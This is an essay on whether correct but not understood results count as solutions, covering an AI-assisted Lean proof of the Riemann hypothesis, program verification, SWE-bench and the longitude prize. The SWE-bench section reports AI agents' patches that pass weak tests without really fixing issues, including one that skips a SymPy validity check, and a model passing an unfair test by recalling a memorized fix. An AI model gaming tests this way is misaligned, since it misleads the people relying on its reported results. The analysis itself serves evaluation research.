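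They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because deciding what an expression refers to can require solving an undecidable problem. This rules out a method that works for every text, but an author can still write a paper that is easy to translate. Having AI turn the Lean proof back into English doesn't help, because somebody would then have to check that the English matches the Lean code and follows the same reasoning as the original paper.

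## Is a problem solved if its proof is correct but not understood?

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code, so there is no published written proof from which the code could differ. Readers can run the code through a checker to find out whether the hypothesis is true, but to learn why it is true they have to read 17 million lines.

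### What the hypothesis states

The zeta function starts as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum is finite when s is greater than 1, and the function can be extended in only one natural way to all complex numbers (numbers of the form a + bi, where a is the *real part*) except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, such as one near 1/2 + 14.13i. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all these other zeros have real part 1/2, which puts them on a single line.

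The position of the zeros limits how far the primes can stray from their expected number. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a standard estimate called the logarithmic integral gives 78,628. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the estimate for primes up to x is never wrong by more than

√x × ln x / 8π

once x is above 2,657. For a million that is about 550. For a trillion it is about 1.1 million, out of 37.6 billion primes. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this as the best possible control over the count.

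The hypothesis is a universal claim. Before November 2026, computers had found more than twelve trillion zeros on the line and none off it, but this did not prove that all the others were on the line.

### The release and the checks

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files. The proof, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions that resemble the zeta function. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge explained the lack of a paper by saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said that this figure was a joke and that he had made the proof longer than it needed to be. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore,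 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had most of the checks done that evening. He reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code compiled without errors and that its main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche, the checker with its own proof of correctness, accepted it in just over three minutes. Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the proof as a single export.

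Some runs did not end in acceptance. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. A checker that stops without a verdict has neither found a fault in the proof nor provided support for it.

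The statement is quick to read. It is Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where it normally has none. Experts in number theory had vetted this definition for Mathlib, so nobody had to rely on one written by Alpöge or Claude.

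The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and the official kernel had accepted it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished a separate set of checks that day with no errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude only operated the checkers, and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the runs. It would be worrying if they had instead asked Claude whether the proof was valid.

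Alpöge and Claude have therefore proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet made the separate decision on whether to award the million-dollar prize.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a second proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres notes, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. For those few hours, mathematicians had not confirmed Masullo's proof but could read it, while nobody could read the first proof, which several checkers had accepted.

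### How much people understand so far

The outline of the Lean proof is clear enough to explain. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into three parts. The first part establishes an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. This limit holds throughout ranges such as 10,000 to 1,000,000, and throughout similar ranges as far out as one likes. The second part shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would make that limit impossible, so there are no zeros on the right. The third part uses the fact that the zeros come in pairs on opposite sides of the line. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, so there are no zeros on the left either.

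Almost all the difficulty is in proving the limit. The proof uses theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another of a different kind. For sums up to a million, it chains together about a thousand theta lifts. Number theorists already knew about theta lifts, but chains whose length grows with the size of the numbers surprised even Alpöge, who credits Claude with the idea.

Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the language of classical number theory, with the help of several AI models. The second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. Someone who read only the guide would understand how the hypothesis follows from those statements but would have to take them on trust.

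The code has also become much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. The theorems are identical to Alpöge's, and Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition. So the original's length of 17 million lines was mostly due to how Alpöge and Claude had written the proof. The shorter code isn't necessarily clearer, but readers have less to work through.

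Landymore's headline that human mathematicians "can't" understand the proof was therefore premature, as it appeared eight days after the release. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the hypothesis as an open problem "until it was solved with artificial intelligence".

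### What the prize requires

Three days after Thorne's talk, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and looked ahead to the "required state of rigorous human understanding". It isn't obvious where this requirement comes from, since the word "understanding" doesn't appear in the institute's rules. They require publication, a two-year wait, general acceptance among mathematicians and a satisfactory answer to the official question.

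The two-year waiting period hasn't started, because an archive on a personal website is not a refereed journal. If a journal published a proof in January 2028, the Clay Mathematics Institute could award the prize in January 2030 at the earliest. The institute can relax its conditions for an outlet if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. Such advice would be easy to get for this proof, so the institute could in principle approve the Lean archive as an outlet.

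To judge whether a solution has been accepted, the institute may look at articles, books, conferences, awards and anything else that indicates a consensus. If it finds a consensus and thinks the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. The records stay confidential for fifty years unless the institute agrees to release them, so outsiders may not learn how much understanding the committee thought was enough.

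In its December statement, the institute wrote that the principles of its rules concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". That reasonably describes how mathematicians usually come to accept a proof, but they can also accept one for other reasons. Most accept the four-colour theorem, although nobody has followed all the cases of its proof by hand. If mathematicians come to accept Alpöge's proof because of the kernels, it will have met the condition as written. The institute has the discretion to ask for more, but it would then be adding a requirement after seeing the proof.

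### How the rules worked for Perelman

The institute has awarded one of its seven prizes, for the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture concerns three-dimensional spaces that are finite in extent and have no edge. If every loop in such a space can shrink to a point without leaving it, the space should be a three-dimensional sphere, apart from stretching and bending. (The surface of a ball has the corresponding property in two dimensions. The surface of a ring doesn't, because a loop around the hole gets stuck.)

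Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in three papers between November 2002 and July 2003, and never submitted them to a journal. The papers were terse, and experts could not tell at first whether the argument was complete. Three teams spent years writing out the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but all of them could be fixed using Perelman's own methods. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced that it was awarding him the Millennium Prize in March 2010, more than seven years after the first paper. Perelman declined it, saying that Richard Hamilton, whose method he had built on, deserved as much credit.

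The earlier version of the rules in force at the time also let the institute accept something other than ordinary journal publication by the solver. So it doesn't seem to matter whether Alpöge writes the accepted account of the Riemann proof himself, since others could write it, as they did for Perelman.

However, the long wait was necessary in Perelman's case because mathematicians had to understand his proof to find out whether it was correct. With the Riemann hypothesis, they knew within a day that the proof was correct. Two years of examination can still help them understand it, but will hardly make them more certain that the theorem is true.

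### Navier–Stokes

The institute had faced a similar situation in September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and expressed the hope that "waves of new human understanding" would follow. In December the institute was firmer on both points. It described the Riemann proof as "found and formally verified" and said that the understanding still missing was "required".

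A week before the September announcement, Tao (2026) warned on social media that a mostly AI-generated solution to this problem might contaminate it "as a source of further advances". He pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters don't need the answer, since they already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do. The problem was valuable largely because of the mathematics that people would develop while working on it. An answer without that mathematics could be worse than no answer if it takes away the reason to develop the mathematics.

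This is a real risk, but work on the equations did not stop. OpenAI's proof relies on an outside force, which the official problem allows, but many specialists also wanted to know what happens without one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a result for that case, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results from that day by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, ranked first and had both a readable paper and a Lean version. The Navier–Stokes result came second, with a paper that was readable but, according to Torres, incomplete. The Riemann hypothesis result came last.

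### An answer or an explanation

On one view, the Riemann hypothesis is solved because it was a yes-or-no question and the answer is known to be yes. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, wrote in October that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". For that purpose, a theorem has to be true and people have to be able to rely on it, but its proof need not be easy to follow.

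Many results depend only on the truth of the hypothesis, because mathematicians had proved them on the assumption that it holds. One concerns the Miller–Rabin test, which tries random bases and leaves a small chance that a composite number passes. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every odd composite number n has a witness below

2(ln n)².

For a number of 300 digits this is at most about 954,000. So if such a number passes with every base up to that limit, it is certainly prime. Before 20 November this was a proof with an unproved assumption, and now it is simply a proof. Nobody needs to know how a theta lift works to use it. (Other methods of proving that a number is prime are faster, so the gain here is in certainty about this test and not in time.)

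On the opposing view, mathematicians pose problems in order to understand something, and a bare "yes" gives them little of that understanding. The topologist William Thurston's 1994 essay on proof and progress is the classic statement of this view. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know the result, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He compared them to someone new to computers who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the list isn't what she wanted. Thurston also complained that too much emphasis on credit for theorems slows mathematics down, a criticism that also applies to an institute offering a million dollars for one.

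Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell" before they check the steps. A good proof makes clear which part resolves the main difficulty, which ideas are new and which steps are routine. Readers can then guess whether the method will work elsewhere. They can also be more confident that a local mistake, such as a misplaced sign, won't ruin the argument, since someone who understands the strategy can probably repair it. Klowden and Tao worry that AI trained only to produce correct proofs will produce "odorless" ones, which pass every formal test but teach readers less than they expected.

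Formal checking weakens part of this argument. If a kernel has accepted every step of a proof, nobody needs a sense of the strategy to be confident that it has no small errors. The main remaining reason to understand the proof is that doing so could help people with further work. For example, a mathematician who understood chains of theta lifts might be able to tell whether they would settle other questions about primes, which the kernel can't do.

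Both sides can agree on these facts and still disagree about the word "solved". Game researchers avoided a similar dispute by naming levels of solution, with Hex on large boards only "ultra-weakly" solved. Tao similarly ranks proofs by how well they have been digested. If "the Riemann problem" means the question that Riemann raised and the institute's official description repeats, it is solved. The hope of understanding was a good reason to ask that question, but a question can be answered before the answer brings understanding. Why the zeros lie on the line is a further question, which so far has only a partial answer.

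### Can a proof be valuable without being correct?

The philosophers Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. In their sense, a proof is formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and it has epistemic value if it can do for mathematicians what proofs are supposed to do.

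They argue that correctness isn't sufficient because a correct proof may establish something that interests nobody, or may be impossible for any human to understand. A program could print true statements about arithmetic all day without contributing anything. This argument is convincing for trivial theorems. For important ones, they go too far when they write that a proof no mathematician can understand doesn't contribute to mathematics. The primality test above benefited from Alpöge's proof on the day the proof appeared. They acknowledge this sort of benefit themselves when they write that merely knowing a theorem is true may help in proving others.

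One part of Weatherall and Wolfson's case against necessity is that no particular formal system is necessary. Logicians value Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, for example, even though it uses a principle that can't be proved within that arithmetic. But it doesn't follow that a proof can do without formal systems altogether. Weatherall and Wolfson concede this, since they doubt that anyone could find an accepted proof that fits no formal system.

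They also observe that mathematicians rarely settle a dispute over an argument by formalising it. This was a fair description of most of mathematics in February 2026, although Hales had already formalised his proof because the referees could not finish checking it. The observation shows only that a proof can be accepted without being formalised, not that proofs needn't be correct.

One of Henri Poincaré's mistakes led to a century of good mathematics. He founded algebraic topology in a series of papers that began in 1895 and were full of errors. In one of them, he claimed that a three-dimensional space must be a sphere if it has the same *homology* as a sphere, which roughly means that a certain way of counting holes gives the same result for both. He later found a counterexample, which one can build by gluing each face of a solid dodecahedron to the opposite face after a tenth of a turn.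 It has the homology of a sphere, but some loops in it can't shrink to a point. So he asked whether a space in which every loop can shrink to a point must be a sphere, and this question became the conjecture that Perelman proved.

An obvious objection is that Poincaré's argument for the false claim wasn't a proof. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that incorrect arguments can't justify anything by themselves, but reply that the value of proof lies in the whole process of constructing, criticising and improving arguments. This is plausible, but correctness still matters in their own example, because the mistake became fruitful when Poincaré discovered it. If everyone had gone on believing the claim, nobody would have had a reason to state the conjecture.

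Weatherall and Wolfson also claim that mathematicians' justification for believing theorems doesn't come from formal proofs. In their view, logic models mathematical reasoning as an engineer's equations model a bridge, and the equations don't hold the bridge up. The Riemann hypothesis is a difficult case for this claim. Nine months after they made it, the formal proof is the main reason anyone has for believing the hypothesis, and there is no complete informal proof for it to model. They could reply that people trust Lean only because logicians designed its rules to match reasoning that mathematicians already accepted. That seems right, but the justification for this theorem still came from the formal proof.

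They are more convincing when they write that AI-generated text contributes to mathematics through what people do with it. Rubinstein's guide and Thorne's lecture are examples. But already knowing that Alpöge's code was correct gave mathematicians a reason to put this effort into it. Few people would spend months studying 17 million lines that might contain a fatal mistake.

### Asking authors to explain

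If understanding matters and correct proofs are easy to produce, a research community can ask authors for direct evidence that they understand their work. STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for its 2027 edition. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission must include a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

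The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the 800 or so that the two previous editions drew. The increase doesn't measure how many authors understood their papers, and it may be partly because authors who did understand them worked faster.

The video requirement is weaker than the Clay Mathematics Institute's, because only one author, rather than the wider community, has to understand the work. It also places the burden on the person who benefits from publication. Without it, a reviewer might spend days working out an argument that its author had never followed. But a video is a weak test of understanding, because an author can read out a script that an AI model wrote, and a reviewer can't interrupt to ask why a lemma is true. A live interview would be better, although twenty minutes for every submission would take 555 hours in total.

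## Does a program that passes its tests solve its problem?

Customers usually judge a program by running it on some inputs and checking the results, rather than by asking its author to explain how it works. In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned that such tests can show that a program has errors but never that it has none.

A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. If the function gives a wrong result for just one pair of numbers, nobody is likely to find that pair by testing.

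Dijkstra knew that testing can sometimes show the absence of bugs. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the essay in which he wrote that it "never" can also makes an exception for functions with few enough inputs to try them all. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, which a computer testing a billion per second could try in about four seconds, though someone would still have to know the right result for each.

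For larger functions, testers have to generalise from the inputs they try. If a program handles every positive number with the same three lines of code, a correct result for 5 is some evidence that the result for 5,000 will also be correct. That evidence is weaker if the tester has overlooked a difference between the two numbers that affects the result.

### The right product

A program can give the specified result for every input and still not be what the customer needed. The software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification, which is checking whether a program meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether it meets the customer's needs.

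Suppose a shop orders a program that adds 20% tax to each item and rounds the tax to the nearest penny. The tax on a 12p sweet is 2.4p, which rounds to 2p, so a customer who buys a hundred sweets pays £2.00 in tax. If the law applies the tax to the whole bill, she should pay £2.40. The program passes every test derived from the specification, because the mistake is in the specification. A misstated theorem in Lean is the same kind of mistake. The shop will find the mistake only by comparing the bills with the law.

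### A proof about the wrong integers

Sometimes a program fails even though its specification is right and someone has proved that the program meets it. The best-known example is *binary search*, a method of finding an entry in a sorted list. The program compares the target with the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain the target, and repeats. Searching a list of a billion entries takes at most 30 steps.

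Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, recalled a lecture at Carnegie Mellon in which Jon Bentley asked the new doctoral students to write a binary search, and most of them got it wrong. Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* contains a version that he proved correct and then tested. Twenty years after the book came out, Bloch learned that this version had an error too.

Such a proof relies on an *invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that the target, if it is in the list, lies between two positions called low and high. Each step keeps this true and narrows the range, so the search must end with the right answer. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traced this method to small examples by Alan Turing and John von Neumann.

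To find the middle, the program computes (low + high)/2. This formula is correct for integers of any size, but many programs store integers in 32 bits, where the largest value is 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,500,000,000, their sum is 2,700,000,000, which doesn't fit. In Java, the sum wraps round to −1,594,967,296. Half of that is −797,483,648, which isn't a valid position in a list.

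The error appears only in lists of more than about a billion entries. Hardly any computer could hold such a list when Bentley wrote his book, so ordinary tests could not have exposed it. The same error went unnoticed for about nine years in the binary search that Bloch wrote for Java's standard library.

One remedy is to compute low + (high − low)/2, which never exceeds high. For the C language, Bloch suggested adding the two numbers first and then converting the sum to a type with no negative values. Four days later, the blog post *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006) objected that this left another fault. The suggestion certainly has one, because C doesn't define the result of adding two signed numbers whose sum is too large, so converting the sum afterwards may be too late.

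*Bentley Overflow Bug* (2006) quotes Bloch's conclusion that careful design, testing, formal methods and code review are all valuable but none is enough alone. However, a formal proof could have caught this error. If Bentley had reasoned about 32-bit integers, he would have had to show that low + high never exceeds 2,147,483,647, which is false for long lists.

### Can anyone prove that a program works?

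James Fetzer's 1988 article *Program verification* argues that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a causal process, and what the computer does depends on its circuits. Fetzer concluded that no proof could guarantee how a program will perform, even in theory.

Binary search illustrates his argument. Bentley's proof about the algorithm is still valid, but the machines that ran the program didn't carry out that algorithm exactly. A proof about 32-bit integers would describe those machines better, but it would still assume, for example, that the memory returns the numbers the program stored there, which an overheated chip may not do.

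Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offered a short refutation of the claim that nobody can ever verify a real program. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and a specification can be trivially true. If it requires only that the program either prints 7 or doesn't, every program meets it on every machine, and the proof takes one step. This is a good answer to the claim, but no customer would pay for a program with such a specification. Once the specification requires the machine to do something in particular, the proof needs an assumption about the machine.

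Lawrence Paulson gives a more useful reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He agrees that programmers work with a model of their machine, which covers such things as word length and memory but usually leaves out faulty compilers and melted components. He writes that each assumption "needs to be addressed somehow, though not necessarily by formal verification", and an engineer can, for example, test the chip and install a fan.

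Fetzer was right that deduction alone can't guarantee what a machine will do, so the proof's assumptions need to be checked too. The proof is still useful, because once engineers know that a program is correct as long as the compiler and the chip work, they can stop looking for mistakes in the program's logic and concentrate on the compiler and the chip.

### Where verified software has failed

If that is right, most of the errors people find in verified software should be in the specifications and assumptions, not in the parts proved correct.

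Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they didn't need to know the right output in advance. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown errors. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

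One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its translation preserves the meaning of the source code. The errors in CompCert lay outside the proved part. Some were in the then-unverified front end, which reads the source code. Others arose because the formal description of one processor left out a rule that a certain number must fit into 16 bits, an oversight much like the one in binary search.

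Yang and colleagues found errors in the middle section of every compiler except CompCert; this section rearranges code to make it run faster. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes a passage reporting that, by early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find a mistranslation, despite about six years of processor time spent searching. The contrast with the other compilers is strong evidence that CompCert's proof made a difference.

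In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified *distributed systems*, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In such systems, several computers work together and have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or one computer crashes. Fonseca's team read and tested the code and found 16 errors. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the systems to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. The team found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

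Some of these errors had serious effects, such as crashing servers or returning wrong results to users. In Verdi, a server that crashed while updating its saved data could lose it. Such errors harm users even though the faulty code is outside the proof, but their location showed the developers where to look. Fonseca's team built a testing tool for the boundary between verified and unverified code that could detect 13 of the 16 errors automatically.

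In 2022 David Monniaux and Sylvain Boulmé examined what could still make CompCert produce wrong code. They pointed to its descriptions of the C language and the processor, and to the way it calls outside programs. An assumption can turn out to matter years after the proof. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that it keeps different programs' data apart, but their proof doesn't cover timing. In 2018 researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks, which recover secret data by measuring how long a processor takes over certain operations.

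### Patches that pass weak tests

Most programs have tests but no proof, and AI agents now write a large share of them. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, measures how well agents repair existing software. Each task gives an agent an *issue*, a real report of a fault or missing feature in one of twelve open-source Python projects, and the code as it was at the time. The agent writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. The patch counts as a solution if it passes the tests the project's developers wrote for their own fix, at least one of which failed before the fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

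Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 patches that three AI tools had written and that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, they found that 68 patches (7.8%) had broken something else.

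The researchers then had an AI model write tests on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, and it produced such tests for 260 patches. One of these patches was for SymPy, an algebra program. SymPy reported an error about imaginary coordinates when someone created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The patch skipped the check whenever automatic evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy would then also accept a point whose coordinates really were imaginary.

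A patch can behave differently from the developers' fix without being wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue descriptions didn't specify the behaviour in question. They estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, counting none of the undecided ones as errors. More testing would not settle the undecided cases until somebody decides what the program should do.

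In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied stronger tests to 11,041 passing patches from the thirty leading agents. Their method included having an AI model write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues attributed 47 failures to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

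An earlier set of additional tests, called UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so the share that fails depends heavily on how thorough the tests are. UTBoost's developers also found that the benchmark sometimes parsed its own test results incorrectly. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that correcting this changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified.

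### Tests that ask for too much

Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests can only reduce the number of patches that pass. Whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends on whether the new tests are right. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the issue is a request for a new way of passing a database password to another program. Their new test uses a number rather than text as the password, and 25 patches fail it because they don't convert the number. The developers' fix does, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords.

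Yu and colleagues had found overly strict tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected or removed them, but others seem to have remained. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked the labels of 90 patches for the web framework Django, 60 that the stronger tests had rejected and 30 that they had accepted. They judged eight of the rejected patches correct and three of the accepted ones wrong, for a total of 55 wrong patches.

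An AI model then judged whether the issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. It judged that the behaviour was required for only 6 of the 55 patches and not required for 32, with most of the rest unclear. No person confirmed these judgements, and 90 patches from one project can't establish a rate for the whole benchmark. Still, the judgements suggest that Yu and colleagues' figure of one in five partly measures how often patches differ from the developers' fix rather than fail to solve the issue.

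Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI reviewers could catch wrong patches that had passed the original tests. Their best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 at a high effort setting, rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches but accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones. Some of those 25 patches may have been correct, if the tests they failed were too strict.

The benchmark's original tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a detail of the developers' fix that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task's tests load a function named "get_annotation", which the issue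 never mentions, so a patch that solves the issue fails if it has no function of that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't described in the issue.

OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 tasks. But it corresponds to 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

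A model can pass an unfair test because it has memorized the published fix. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. The model's patch passed the tests, but that is poor evidence that it could have solved the problem from the issue alone.

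OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken as well. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass.

### What maintainers accept

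In an open-source project, a *maintainer* decides whether to merge a patch into the code, and may reject one that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged long before. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. They said they would merge only 68% of the human-written patches.

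METR divided the share of a model's patches that maintainers would merge by that 68% baseline, so a share of 34% gives an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A badly written patch can still solve the problem, so the share that maintainers turned down is not the share that was wrong. Maintainers also judged whether they would want to look after the code, which the tests don't measure.

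Human judgements of patches also vary. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. Testing is more consistent, since the same test normally gives the same result on the same patch, but that result can be wrong every time.

METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose patch had the same faults would usually get comments from the maintainer and submit a corrected version.

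## How can a solution be accepted when no trial is long enough to confirm it?

Testing a clock for use at sea once meant sending it across the Atlantic. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a reward for a way to find a ship's longitude, its position east or west. A navigator can work this out by comparing the ship's local time with the time at a known place, because the Earth turns one degree every four minutes. If it is noon on the ship when a clock set to London time shows three in the afternoon, the ship is 45 degrees west of London. But no clock then kept time well enough on a rolling ship.

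The Act offered £10,000 for "a proper Method" accurate to one degree, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree, according to the transcription from Royal Museums Greenwich. Half a degree is two minutes of clock time, so on a six-week voyage to the West Indies a watch could gain or lose an average of about 2.9 seconds a day (120/42). A watch that gains or loses a steady amount is as good as a perfect one if the navigator knows the amount before sailing.

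### One watch or a method?

John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, spent decades on the problem. His son William sailed to Jamaica in 1761 with Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch now called H4. After correction for its steady daily loss, the watch was about five seconds slow on arrival, well within the 120-second limit. The Board of Longitude, which judged the entries, wasn't satisfied. Nobody knew Jamaica's longitude accurately enough to confirm such a small error, and one good result might have been luck.

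For a second trial, in 1764, the Board sent astronomers ahead to Barbados to establish the island's longitude from the moons of Jupiter. William declared H4's daily rate before he sailed. After 47 days H4 was wrong by about 39 seconds, a third of what the Act allowed.

The Board accepted this result but still didn't pay the full reward. It offered Harrison half if he explained how the watch worked and handed over his timekeepers, and the other half once it had evidence that other people could make such watches. Parliament made these conditions law in 1765. Harrison objected that he had met the terms of 1714 and that the judges had added new ones after seeing his solution. He also had reason to doubt their neutrality, because Nevil Maskelyne, who joined the Board that year as Astronomer Royal, favoured a rival method based on the position of the Moon.

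The Board could answer that the 1714 Act rewarded a method, which Cambridge Digital Library notes had to be "practicable and useful at sea". H4 had taken years to build, and only Harrison knew how. The navy needed hundreds of timekeepers, and two successful voyages by one watch were little evidence that the next watch would work.

There is a standard formula for how little. Suppose each new attempt with a method has the same unknown chance of success, and we start with no idea what that chance is. After n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

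(n + 1)/(n + 2),

as Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain in a discussion of software. H4's two voyages give a probability of 3/4 that the same watch would succeed again. But for the method of building watches, H4 is only one success, which gives 2/3 for the next watch. This is too pessimistic, since a clockmaker who examined H4 could see why it kept good time. That is also a good argument for disclosure, because nobody could use such knowledge until Harrison shared it.

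Later events gave each side some support. The watchmaker Larcum Kendall finished a copy of H4 in 1769, and it performed very well on James Cook's second voyage. So others could build Harrison's design, though Kendall's copy cost about £450. Three watches of John Arnold's own design did badly on the same voyage, which suggests the Board was right not to treat a good sea watch as a routine product.

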